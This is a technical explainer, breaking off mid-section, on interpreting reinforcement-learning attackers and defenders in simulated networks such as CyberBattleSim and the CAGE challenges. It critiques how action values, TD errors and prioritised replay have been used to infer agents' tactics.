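# Explaining What Reinforcement-Learning Agents Learn in Simulated Computer Networks

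## Simulated networks and the agents trained in them

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Security researchers use it to train agents, which are programs that attack or defend a computer network on their own. Researchers usually call the attackers red and the defenders blue, after the teams in security exercises. A trained agent's strategy is stored in the weights of a neural network, which are numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain those numbers, or the behaviour they produce, in terms a person can follow.

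Agents learn in artificial networks because they can't practise on a live company network. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulated networks, in which code tracks each machine's state, from emulated ones, which consist of virtual machines. Emulation is more realistic but much slower. A single training run on a fairly small network took several days in CyGIL, an emulated environment, according to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023). Most of the research therefore uses simulation.

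### The learning loop

For example, an attacker that has broken into one Windows workstation might be trying to reach a database server. It can probe another machine to identify its operating system, crack the workstation's password store, or try to connect to the server. The connection fails without the server's login, which is in the password store.

At each step of training, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a numerical reward and a new observation. An episode ends after a set number of steps or once the attack succeeds, and the simulator then resets the network for the next episode. The state is the full set of facts about the network at a given moment, including which machines the attacker controls, where passwords are stored, and which services are running. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. At the start of the example,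 the attacker does not know what the password store contains and may not know that the server exists.

Researchers call a problem of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process. It has seven parts: the states, the actions, the possible observations, the probability of each observation, the probability of moving from one state to another, the rewards and a discount factor. Partial observability matters when explaining an agent because two different states can produce the same observation, and an agent without memory has to treat them alike. A choice that looks foolish to someone who can see the whole network may therefore be the best one available to the agent.

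A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It can specify a single action or give a probability for each one (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step later is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on.

Suppose γ is 0.95, capturing the server earns 100 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. If the agent cracks the password store now and connects at the next step, its discounted reward is 0.95 × 100, or 95 points. Probing first delays the capture by a step and lowers the total to 90.25. Trying to connect at once, with a one-point penalty for the failed attempt, lowers it to 89.25. These totals are called action values, or Q-values. Each is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking a given action, provided it plays well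 from then on. Only cracking makes progress, but the three values are close because the agent can still do the right thing after a wasted step. Small gaps between action values can therefore separate a sensible move from a pointless one.

### Deep Q-learning and PPO

Q-learning starts with arbitrary action values and corrects them with experience. After each step it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

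where s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward received, s′ the state that followed and α a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. Let every value in the example begin at zero and let α be 0.1. The first time the attacker connects with the login in hand, it collects 100 points, and the value of connecting rises from 0 to 10. Cracking the password store still has a value of zero. It changes only at the next update for that action, when it rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 10, or 0.95. Knowledge of the prize creeps backwards one step per update, and on a long attack path the opening moves can look worthless for much of the training.

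A table of values becomes unmanageable in a sizable computer network, so deep Q-learning replaces it with a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs one value per action. It stores past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on batches drawn from it. A second copy of the neural network, updated less often, supplies the value of the next state so that the training target doesn't shift with every correction. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained attackers this way, keeping 20,000 experiences, drawing 128 at a time and refreshing the second copy every ten episodes. Their agent normally chose a random action with a probability that fell from 0.90 to 0.10 over 5,000 steps, and otherwise took the action with the highest value. Someone inspecting such an agent has a value for every action at every moment, the errors that drove each correction,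 and a record of which experiences the agent trained on.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Its policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula (the exponential of each score divided by the sum of all the exponentials) converts the scores to probabilities, from which the agent draws its action. A second estimate, the critic, predicts the reward to expect from the current situation. After the agent has acted for a while, PPO compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. It raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one round, commonly about 20 percent, which keeps one lucky episode from changing the policy drastically. PPO needs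 no separate schedule for random exploration because its randomness comes from the action probabilities and decreases as they concentrate on a few actions.

PPO provides logits, probabilities, the policy entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) and the critic's predictions. It does not provide action values, and logits are a poor substitute for them. An action value of 95 is a forecast in points, whereas a logit of 95 can be interpreted only relative to the other logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of roughly 67, 24 and 9 percent, and so do logits of 102, 101 and 100.

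### CyberBattleSim

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, a simulator for training attackers, in 2021. It covers the stage after a break-in, when an intruder who already controls one machine moves from that machine to others in the network (Microsoft, *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models*, 2021). The attacker can exploit a vulnerability on a machine it controls or on another machine, or connect to another machine with stolen credentials. Each vulnerability is a rule that specifies which machines have it, how likely an exploit is to succeed and what the attacker gains, such as a leaked password, so no attack code runs. Rewards depend on the value of what the attacker captures. Goel and colleagues, for example, give 100 points for a domain controller, the server that manages logins across a company, and 10 for a workstation.

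The simulator comes with a basic defender that wipes and reinstalls machines at random, and Kunz and colleagues later added a defender that learns. Goel and colleagues used four networks and trained their attackers without an adaptive opponent, so the only defences were each network's fixed access rules and the placement of its weaknesses.

| Network | Layout | Machines in total | Exploitable machines |
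|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | open, several routes | 12 | 9 |
| CC22 | fixed chain | 22 | 12 |
| CC100 | fixed chain | 100 | 70 |
| CC500 | fixed chain | 500 | 350 |

The totals include firewalls and other equipment that the attacker cannot take over. (Kunz and colleagues count ten machines in Microsoft's capture-the-flag network, perhaps because they leave some of these out.)

CTF stands for capture the flag, a type of hacking contest. The machines in the CTF network represent services such as a website, a code repository, cloud storage and a document server, and most can be broken into in more than one way. An attacker can, for example, find an access token in old versions of the code or reuse a password from somewhere else, so it has to choose which machine to target next.

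In the chain networks, the designers have fixed the order of capture. Linux and Windows machines alternate, and each captured machine yields the login for the next. For example, cracking the password manager on a Windows machine gives access to the Linux machine after it. The final machine holds the flag. The agent still has to learn which technique works on which system and how to avoid traps, such as searching a Linux machine for a list of recently opened Windows files. If every trained attacker captures the machines of CC100 in the same order, that order comes from the network's design.

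Goel and colleagues list 15 kinds of action for the chains and 18 for CTF, with labels such as "connect over SSH". A complete action in CyberBattleSim also specifies the machines involved and, for a connection, the port and credential, so one label can cover many different moves, some useful and some impossible.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is a simulator used mainly to train defenders. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2021, run on it. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the organiser, The Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP), as a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The second and fourth challenges matter most for research on explaining agents.

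In CAGE Challenge 2, from 2022, a single agent must protect a factory's network. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) counts 13 machines in three subnets: five user machines, an enterprise subnet of three machines plus the defender's own, and an operational subnet of four, including the server that keeps the factory running. The defender observes 52 bits, four for each machine. It has 145 actions, which matches the organisers' description. Two of them, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 come from 11 actions that can each be applied to any of the 13 machines: analysing it, removing an intruder, restoring it from a clean copy, or installing one of eight kinds of decoy service.

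The organisers' account is Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. They break an attack into five steps: finding machines, finding the services on one of them, exploiting a weakness, gaining full control (root access), and disrupting the operational server. Timing matters for the defender, since removal works only before the attacker has root access, and after that only a restore will do. The reward at each step is a sum of penalties:

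R = −0.1 (user machines under root control − 1) − (servers under root control) − (1 if the defender restores a machine) − 10 (if the attacker disrupts the operational server)

The first term subtracts one because the attacker holds one user machine from the start and cannot lose it. A perfect score is zero.

The attackers in this challenge are scripted and do not learn. B-line starts with knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Bates and colleagues describe that knowledge as partial, while *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes it as full. Meander has no knowledge of the layout and tries to take every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone. A simulated user adds false alarms.

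CAGE Challenge 4, released in 2024, is larger and less predictable. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, five defenders each protect their own part of the network, and some of them can exchange messages of only eight bits. Every episode generates new security zones with one to six servers and three to ten user machines each. The defender's observation reserves a slot for each possible machine and fills the unused slots with zeros. The same slot can therefore describe a server in one episode and be unused in the next, so an explanation that refers to "machine 7" may hold for only one episode.

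Time also works differently in CAGE 4, where an analysis takes two steps, a restore takes five, and the defender cannot cancel an action it has begun. Every machine has simulated users, and the main penalties are for leaving them unable to work. Each 500-step episode covers three phases of a military mission, and the penalties change with the phase. In one operational zone, for example, the penalty for a user's failed task is one point before that zone's mission begins and ten points while it is active.

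The standard attacker in CAGE 4 is again a script, but it chooses its actions at random, using a table of probabilities that Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) print in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. For example, on a machine where it has ordinary user access, it is equally likely to scan for more machines or try to gain root access, unless it has already scanned that subnet, in which case it always tries to gain root access. Rice and colleagues also found defects in how the simulator executes and penalizes actions. Even so, CAGE 4 is now the common benchmark for teams of learned defenders, and the two defenders used as reference points were both trained with PPO.

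### Why a score does not show a strategy

The usual record of training is a reward curve, a plot of points earned per episode. It shows whether the agent is improving, but many different strategies can produce the same curve. Under the CAGE 2 formula, for example, a defender that restores ten machines for no reason loses 10 points, and so does one that fails to detect an attacker who keeps root access to one extra user machine for 100 steps.

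Something like this happened in the competition, where the three leading entries each lost about 3.5 points on average over 30 steps against B-line. Kiely and colleagues counted each entry's actions and found that the first relied on analysing machines and removing the intruder early, while the other two placed decoys throughout the network, though not the same ones. Counting actions was a simple form of explanation, and the organisers were careful about its limits. The first entry's action counts closely resembled those of an entry outside the top three, but without a record of what each defender had observed when it acted, nobody could say that the two strategies were the same.

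The same difficulty arises with attacking agents. Goel and colleagues warn that an attacker may accumulate reward by repeating easy actions, such as connecting to a code repository, without getting further into the network. Microsoft pointed out early on that an agent can do well in a fixed network by memorising a sequence of moves. Until the network changed, that agent would score as well as one that responds to what it observes.

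People want to know more about an agent than its score for two main reasons. The first is debugging. A developer whose attacker has stalled needs to know whether it has stopped exploring, settled on a useless action or simply not yet found a password, since each calls for a different fix. The explanation has to be correct about one agent in one simulator, and it has to come soon enough to be useful. The second reason is threat modelling, in which a security team studies a trained attacker to decide which machines to watch or where to put decoys. This is much harder because the explanation must be correct and the agent must also resemble real intruders, although the simulator leaves out most of what a real network contains. A method that is excellent for debugging can therefore be of little value for threat modelling.

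Methods also differ in whether they explain a finished policy or follow it as it develops. Most explain a finished policy, an approach that Saulières calls post-hoc when the policy was not readable to begin with. These methods need only the trained agent and a simulator to run it in. Goel and colleagues argue for examining the policy during training, because an agent may commit to a narrow tactic long before the reward curve shows a problem. This requires access to the training run, including stored experiences and intermediate versions of the agent's network, and the recorded behaviour is partly noise. Under the exploration schedule that Goel and colleagues normally used, nine in ten of the attacker's actions were random at the start and one in ten at the end. A log of the attacker's early actions therefore contains mostly random choices, whereas its action values at the same moment are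 its own estimates, however poor.

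## Tracking action values during training

Goel and colleagues record an attacker's action values throughout training and look for the kind of action whose values rise above the others. They interpret that kind of action as the tactic the agent is settling on.

### The procedure and its results

The researchers log a value for every state-action pair the agent visits. They then average these values across states for each kind of action, so that cracking a password manager, for example, has a single score at each stage of training. They compare the scores between episodes and identify the action with the highest score.

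The Q-learning update moves each action's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, so an action that keeps leading to rewards should end up with a higher value than the others. PPO agents have no action values, so the researchers average their logits instead.

Goel and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning attacker for 40 episodes of 400 steps each. At first, the average action values were low and close together. Later, one action in each network had a higher average than the others.

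| Network | Top action | Leading by episode | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | ProbeLinux | 25 | a deliberate turn to reconnaissance |
| CC22 | CrackKeePass | 35 | reliable password theft once the attacker has mapped part of the network |
| CC100 | CrackKeePass | 35 | password theft as a robust tactic |
| CC500 | ProbeWindows | 40 | reconnaissance before attack in a large network |

The ProbeLinux and ProbeWindows actions check which operating system another machine runs. CrackKeePass opens the password manager on a Windows machine, and CrackKeePassX does the same on Linux.

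The actions with the highest average values changed during training. In CC22, the highest early on were CrackKeePassX and connections over RDP (Windows remote desktop) and Git (the code repository service). In CC100, they included connections to a MySQL database and to Git. In CTF, five actions, including Git connections and CrackKeePassX, had negative averages throughout. Goel and colleagues took this as a sign that those actions were ineffective under the rewards and exploration schedule they used. They concluded that attackers prefer direct theft in the smaller chains and reconnaissance in the largest one. They added that, for people who train human red teams, the CC500 result validates the training regime as producing realistic, step-by-step attacks.

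They then repeated the analysis with PPO. In CTF, the PPO agent began by favouring pings and MySQL connections and ended with ProbeLinux ranked highest, as the Q-learning agent had. In CC500, they report that both algorithms came to favour ProbeWindows and Git connections, although PPO's averages changed more smoothly. They infer that the ranking comes from the attack problem rather than the algorithm. But the agreement in CC500 is weaker than it sounds, because elsewhere in the same paper the PPO agent settles on Git connections from episode 28 until training ends.

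### How averaging can mislead

Suppose an attacker spends 90 percent of its time in state A, where it has no login for the next machine, and 10 percent in state B, where it has one. The action values are as follows.

| | Probing | Connecting |
|---|---|---|
| State A (90% of visits) | 5 | −1 |
| State B (10% of visits) | 0 | 40 |
| Average weighted by visits | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Average with both states equal | 2.5 | 19.5 |

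The agent's policy is to probe in state A and connect in state B, which is sensible. If the researcher weights the states by visits, probing has the highest average value and the agent looks cautious. Counting each state once gives connecting the highest average by a wide margin, which makes the same agent look aggressive. Goel and colleagues describe their averages as "state-aggregated", which could mean either method.

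When only the actions the agent takes are logged and it doesn't explore randomly, this agent never connects in state A or probes in state B, so the log contains a 5 for probing and a 40 for connecting. These averages come from different states, so comparing them does little to show which action the agent would choose in either.

Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. As an attacker improves, it finds logins more often and spends more time in states like B. If B's share of the visits rises from 10 to 20 percent, the visit-weighted average for probing falls to 4.0 and the average for connecting rises to 7.2. On a chart this would look like a change of tactics, even though neither the action values nor the policy has changed.

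Each average also combines all the moves that share a label. For example, the score for "connect over RDP" covers every target machine and password, even though one correct connection can have a high value and nearly all the others have none.

The chain networks contain a real example of this. Microsoft's published code for generating them lists a cost for each action on each kind of machine. CrackKeePassX costs 1 point on a Linux machine, where it yields the next login, and 100 points on a Windows machine, where it is a trap. An attacker needs it on each Linux machine along the way, but its average also includes the mistaken uses on Windows. CrackKeePass is just as essential on Windows machines, and the code sets no such trap for it on Linux. If the agent receives the costs as penalties, this difference could be enough to put CrackKeePass ahead of CrackKeePassX in CC22 and CC100. CrackKeePass's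 lead also doesn't show that the agent prefers password theft to other approaches, since stolen passwords are the only way to move along the chain.

When logits are averaged across states, a few states in which the policy is extremely certain can also determine how the actions rank. If there are two actions and one's logit is 10 points higher than the other's, the policy already chooses it more than 99.99 percent of the time. Raising the gap to 20 hardly affects behaviour, but it doubles that state's contribution to the difference between the actions' average logits.

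### Errors in the values

Action values can be wrong even before anyone averages them. One cause is that the Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions. Suppose two actions are both worth zero, and the agent's estimate of each is off by one point, with equal chances of being too high or too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the larger of the two averages +0.5 instead of zero. With 15 actions, the number in the chain networks, the largest estimate averages almost exactly +1. The agent then uses this inflated figure to update the value of the preceding action, and the error spreads to earlier actions.

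In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt and colleagues compared a deep Q-learning agent's predicted values in six Atari games with the discounted rewards the agent collected after training. The predictions were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In the two most extreme games, the agent's scores fell as its predicted values rose, so someone tracking only the values would have missed the decline.

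Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one copy of the neural network to choose the best next action and the other to estimate its value, so an error that makes an action look best in one copy doesn't automatically inflate its estimated value. The resulting estimates were much closer to the real returns, although *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that the correction is only partial. Goel and colleagues give the uncorrected update. Inflating every value by the same amount would not change the ranking of actions, but this update tends to inflate values more for actions that lead to poorly explored states, where the estimates are noisiest.

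Actions that the agent rarely tries cause a different problem. A neural network outputs a value for every action in every state, even if the agent has no experience of it. Without that experience, the value reflects the network's initial random weights and what it has learned from similar states. In the chains, the exploration rate falls to 10 percent after 5,000 steps. If random choices are spread evenly over the 15 kinds of action, each one comes up by chance fewer than three times in a 400-step episode, and those tries are scattered over many machines and passwords. A connection also fails unless the agent has the right login, so an agent that connects at random mostly learns that connecting doesn't work.

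An action with a low average in one run can be the best one available at some point in another. Git connections in CTF had a negative average throughout the 40-episode run. In a separate experiment in the same network, Goel and colleagues trained a Q-learning attacker for 30,000 steps and twice had a simulated defender disable the action that was performing best, which was ProbeLinux the first time and the Git connection the second. The experiment also tested how much the attacker depended on ProbeLinux, its supposed main tactic in this network. When the defender disabled it, the reward dipped briefly and recovered.

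Changes to the reward can shift action values too, even when they have no effect on what the agent should do. Developers often add small rewards for progress so that an agent doesn't have to reach the final prize before it learns anything, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The developer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. For an attacker, it might be ten points for each machine under its control. At every step, the agent receives an extra reward of

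γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent moves from s to s′, it gains the discounted potential of s′. At the following step it loses the potential of s′, and because that step is itself discounted, the two amounts cancel exactly. If the final state has a potential of zero, all that remains is the potential of the state in which the agent started:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The shift is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. Bates and colleagues warn that the dense, heavily engineered rewards common in cyber simulators can push agents towards worse policies.

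Even a safe addition can reorder the averages, however. In the earlier example, the agent's log contained a 5 for probing in state A and a 40 for connecting in state B. If B has a potential of 50, because the attacker is close to its goal there, and A has a potential of zero, the value of connecting in B falls to −10 and the value of probing there falls to −50. Connecting in B is still 40 points better, and the agent behaves exactly as before. In the log, though, probing now has the higher average, 5 against −10. This can't happen if both averages cover the same states with the same weights, because the potentials then lower both by the same amount.

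### Reconnaissance or too little training?

The layout of the chain makes it doubtful that the CC500 result shows an agent in a large network learning to look around before it attacks, though that reading is why the result seems to offer the most to someone studying attackers. To capture a machine in Microsoft's code, the agent has to find its password on the previous machine and then connect with it. ProbeWindows does neither, and it doesn't uncover new machines. It confirms that a machine the attacker already knows about runs Windows. The stolen login has usually revealed that already, since RDP passwords in the chain belong to Windows machines and SSH passwords to Linux ones.

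The attacker also had very little training for a network of this size. When Goel and colleagues compared algorithms at the start of their study, they trained the CC500 agents for 800,000 steps (200 episodes of 4,000 steps), fifty times as many as in the run that produced the ProbeWindows result. Kunz and colleagues trained their agents for 300,000 steps in the much smaller capture-the-flag network, partly because their defenders needed that long to learn to keep the network available.

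An episode of 400 steps is also too short for the whole attack. CC500 has 350 exploitable machines, and at two moves each, a flawless attacker would need about 700 steps. In 400 steps it could capture at most 200 machines, so no agent in this run can have reached the flag at the end. Even in longer episodes, the flag would have little effect on the opening moves, because a discount factor of 0.95 reduces a reward 100 steps away to less than 1 percent of its original value.

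The values also had little time to settle. The researchers refreshed the second copy of the neural network, which supplies the value of the next state, every ten episodes. If the agent stored its values in a table, information about a reward could travel back only one step with each refresh, and the values in the last ten episodes would reflect about four steps of reward. A neural network can do better because it treats similar states alike, but 40 episodes is still a short time to learn the value of a long attack.

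An undertrained agent might well favour ProbeWindows if it had learned little beyond avoiding large penalties. In Microsoft's code, the action carries a penalty of 1 point on a Windows machine and 5 on a Linux machine, while the worst traps carry a penalty of 100. Goel and colleagues report that ProbeWindows led by episode 40, but the run ended there, so they can't show whether the lead would have lasted.

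Repeating the result with PPO doesn't settle the question, because a second agent could have learned the same low-penalty habit. The agent's other favourite action in CC500, connecting through Git, is harder to explain. Goel and colleagues call Git connections a critical way of moving through this network, but in Microsoft's version of the chain, no machine runs a Git service and no password gives access to one. Unless the researchers changed the network, a Git connection there always fails.

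Wrong labels may be part of the problem. The simulator's graph wrapper code lists local exploits first, then remote exploits, then connection types. If the actions are numbered from one in that order, action 4 is CrackKeePassX and action 11 is an RDP connection, and an attacker in the chain needs both. Goel and colleagues label action 4 as ProbeWindows and action 11 as the Git connection. They say they took the labels automatically from the simulator, and a different version may order them differently, so mislabeling is only a possibility. Their labels for CTF are also odd. Their description of that network names four individual actions, including scanning a web page's content and using an access token to reach stored data, but none of the four appears in their list of 18. Anyone repeating the analysis should run the top action once and check what changes in the simulator before interpreting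 its name.

This evidence fits either a learned preference for reconnaissance or too little training, and too little training is the simpler explanation. Longer runs from several random initializations would help, since a preference that came from the initial weights should vary between runs. Checking when the agent probes would also help. An attacker that uses reconnaissance should probe when it doesn't know a machine's operating system, then choose an action that depends on the result. If it keeps probing machines it has already identified, or captures just as many machines with the probe disabled, then the probe isn't guiding its attacks as the reconnaissance explanation assumes.

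### More reliable ways to use action values

A developer can avoid most of these problems by comparing actions within a single state. The gap between the best action and the runner-up doesn't depend on how often the agent visits other states. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the gap either, because it shifts both values by the same amount. Goel and colleagues include the separation between the top action and its alternatives among their signals, and it is much easier to interpret state by state than as an average.

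A developer could choose a fixed set of test situations before training begins and record how the agent ranks its actions in each one at regular intervals. Because the situations stay the same, any change in the ranking comes from the agent. In one situation, the attacker has just captured a Windows machine and not yet opened its password manager. In another, it has an SSH login that it hasn't used. Given the chain's design, the attacker should crack the password manager in the first situation and connect in the second. An agent may have a high average value for probing and still be competent if it connects as soon as it has the login. If it keeps probing instead, it has a problem that the developer can investigate.

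In the earlier database server example, the estimated values of cracking the password store and making a pointless probe differed by less than five points. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much the estimates fluctuate between checkpoints and between training runs. Actions can be compared in the same way for PPO by using logits. If two logits in the same state differ by one point, the action with the higher logit is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

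A developer can also check action values against the rewards the agent later collects. After stopping training and switching off random exploration, the developer runs the agent, records the value of the chosen action at each step, and later compares it with the discounted rewards that followed. If the agent predicts 60 points and typically collects 5, that prediction is not a useful basis for explaining its tactics.

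*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared predicted with actual returns for agents playing the Atari games Asterix and Asteroids. Over episodes of 4,500 steps, the predictions followed the actual returns closely except in a few short stretches and at the end, where they were too high. Those agents used a learning rule that doesn't take the maximum over action values, so their accuracy doesn't carry over to an ordinary deep Q-learning attacker. Such an attacker may well make the same error at the end, because an agent without information about when the simulator will stop the episode will keep predicting rewards it never receives.

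This check covers only the actions that the agent chooses. To test an alternative, the developer can restore a saved state of the simulator, force the agent to take the other action and let it follow its policy from there. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how much better or worse the alternative is, without relying on the neural network's figures. This would be impractical on a live company network, but a simulator can replay the same moment as often as needed.

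Even an accurate action value predicts only reward, and an agent can earn reward without progressing through the network. Microsoft's *Benchmark on baseline agent implementations* describes a small chain of machines in which an attacker that owns every machine can still earn points by exploiting the remaining weaknesses on them. Microsoft ended each game as soon as the attacker owned the whole network, and the deep Q-learning agent, which got there fastest, left some reward uncollected. A developer who wants to know whether a high-valued action advances the attack therefore needs to record which machines the agent captures after taking it.

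## Prediction errors, replay and entropy as warning signs

Training also produces measures of how wrong an agent's predictions are and how firmly it has settled on particular actions. Goel and colleagues use them as warning signs. In their experiments, both measures changed sharply while the reward curve still looked healthy, so a developer who watches them might catch a failing run early.

### TD error and prioritised replay

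The temporal-difference (TD) error is the part of the Q-learning rule in square brackets:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The temporal-difference error compares the agent's prediction for an action with a better-informed estimate one step later, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the database server example, the first successful connection gave an error of 100, and the next would give an error of 90. The error is positive when the outcome is better than the agent predicted and negative when it is worse.

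Ordinary deep Q-learning draws experiences from the replay buffer with equal probability. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) proposed drawing those with large errors more often, because the agent probably has more to learn from them. They illustrated the idea with a task much like the chain networks, in which the agent earns a reward only if it picks the right one of two actions n times in a row, and a single mistake ends the episode. Random play succeeds once in 2ⁿ attempts, so few of the stored experiences are useful. Replaying those with the largest errors first greatly reduced the number of updates the agent needed. On Atari games, adding prioritised replay to deep Q-learning raised the score in 41 of 49 games.

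Each stored experience i has a priority, which determines its probability of being drawn:

pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

The sum runs over the whole buffer. The small offset ε gives experiences with no error some chance of selection. The exponent α, which is not the learning rate, sets how strongly errors affect selection. Goel and colleagues used an exponent of 0.6 and an offset of 0.01. With those settings, experiences with errors of 1.0 and 0.1 have priorities of 1.01 and 0.11, and the first is (1.01 / 0.11)^0.6, or about 3.8, times as likely to be drawn as the second. An exponent of 1 would make it 9.2 times as likely, and an exponent of 0 would make the two equally likely.

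Drawing surprising experiences more often overrepresents them in the agent's training. To correct this, the algorithm multiplies each update by a weight of (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of experiences in the buffer. The correction is complete when β is 1. Goel and colleagues set it to 0.7. The experience with the larger error is replayed 3.8 times as often as the other, but each replay counts only 0.39 times as much, so its relative influence is about 1.5 times what it would be under ordinary replay.

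Priorities also go out of date, because the algorithm recalculates an experience's error only when it replays that experience. New experiences enter the buffer with the highest priority so that the agent replays each at least once. An experience may therefore rank near the top only because it is new.

### Large errors without a lesson

Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 10 points half the time and 0 otherwise, so its correct value is 5. An agent that has learned this value exactly will still be off by 5 points every time. With the settings above, prioritised replay draws this experience 2.6 times as often as one with an error of 1, even if the agent could still learn from the smaller error.

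A plot of the average error size wouldn't show the agent learning this value. When the agent predicts 3, its errors are +7 and −3, which average 5 in size. When it predicts 5, they are +5 and −5, which also average 5 in size. The average size is 5 for every prediction between 0 and 10. If the developer keeps the plus and minus signs, however, the average error falls from +2 to zero as the prediction improves from 3 to 5.

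In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) separate error due to chance from error that learning can remove. For a prediction of 3, the average squared error is 29, of which 25 comes from chance and 4 from the prediction being 2 points too low. They train several neural networks that each predict a range of outcomes, then use the disagreement between the networks to estimate the learnable part and the spread of their combined prediction to estimate the part due to chance. Agents that set replay priorities from both estimates did better on 57 Atari games than agents with ordinary prioritised replay. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) takes a simpler approach, replacing the error from a single experience with an estimate of the average error in that state.

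Schaul and colleagues warned in their original paper that TD errors can mislead when rewards are noisy or the agent can't observe the whole state. Attackers in CyberBattleSim can't observe the whole state, and their rewards are often noisy. In the chain networks, Microsoft's code sets no success probabilities for individual exploits, but noise may come from another source. If the neural network outputs one value for "connect over SSH" and other code picks the target and password, the same choice will sometimes capture a machine and sometimes fail. The resulting errors would persist however long the agent trained.

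Small TD errors can mislead too. An attacker that predicts no reward and receives none has a TD error of zero, even though it is achieving nothing.

### Prioritised replay in the large networks

Goel and colleagues first used priorities to find when their attackers were learning most. They kept experiences with a reward above 2 points, then tracked the average priority and the number of different high-priority states. Both settled quickly in CTF and CC22. In CC100 and CC500, the priorities kept fluctuating and the set of high-priority states stayed large, which they attribute to slower convergence. They think a series of spikes in CC500, between roughly 9,000 and 18,000 training batches, probably occurred because the attacker discovered new routes or passwords. They also suggest that defenders could use the high-priority states to decide where to put decoys.

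Network size alone could explain much of this. CC500 has far more machines to capture than CC22, so it has many more rewarding states. To test whether the spikes mark discoveries, a developer could list the experiences behind each spike and check whether the attacker had just found a new password or machine.

The researchers then compared attackers with and without prioritised replay in the two largest networks. Prioritised replay lowered the reward and made learning less stable in both. In CC100, it kept TD errors high for much longer. In CC500, both attackers had large errors early on, but the errors fell more slowly and kept fluctuating with prioritised replay. Goel and colleagues conclude that the algorithm kept replaying short-lived, uninformative experiences. They attribute the poor results to this rather than to too little exploration, too short a training run or poor hyperparameters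 (settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training).

Goel and colleagues report only one configuration of prioritised replay, so they can't rule out those settings. The most obvious one to check is the learning rate. It was the only existing setting that Schaul and colleagues had to change when they added prioritised replay to their agents. They cut it to a quarter of its previous value because replaying large errors more often made the typical update larger. Goel and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.005, and the same cut would have made it 0.00125. Their optimiser, Adam, partly adjusts for the size of updates, so the right cut may be different. But a learning rate that is too high for prioritised replay could also cause persistent errors and poor rewards, and Goel and colleagues don't report trying a lower one.

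Goel and colleagues describe their replay settings as standard practice. Their exponent of 0.6 matches the one Schaul and colleagues originally used, but their correction, β, differs. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 and raised it steadily to 1 by the end of training, when they expected unbiased updates to matter most. Goel and colleagues report a value of 0.7 and no schedule. Schaul and colleagues also limited rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1. Without such a limit, an error of 100 points, the value of an ordinary machine in Microsoft's chain, would be about 16 times as likely to be replayed as an error of 1 point.

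Goel and colleagues blame experiences that the algorithm keeps replaying after they have stopped being relevant, but their buffer holds only 20,000 experiences. That covers the last five episodes in CC500, where each episode has 4,000 steps, and two-thirds of the whole run in CTF. Stale experiences should therefore be less of a problem in CC500, unless the policy there changes a lot within a few episodes.

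Part of the gap in TD errors could also come from how the researchers measured them. Suppose half the experiences in a buffer have an error of 1.0 and half have an error of 0.1. A batch drawn evenly has an average error of 0.55, while a prioritised batch has an average of about 0.81. If the researchers averaged the errors over training batches, the attacker with prioritised replay would seem to make worse predictions even if its neural network were identical. Measuring both attackers on the same evenly drawn sample would remove this bias. The bias would not explain the lower rewards, which are good evidence that this configuration failed. Further runs with a lower learning rate and a rising β would be needed to test whether prioritised replay is unsuited to large networks.

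### A network that changes during training

TD errors are more convincing as a sign that the environment has changed. Goel and colleagues trained attackers in the CTF network for 20 episodes of 1,500 steps under three conditions. In the first, the network stayed the same. In the second, a defender restored each captured machine with a probability of 0.3. In the third, a defender twice disabled the best-performing action, first ProbeLinux at about batch 15,000 and then the Git connection at about batch 21,000.

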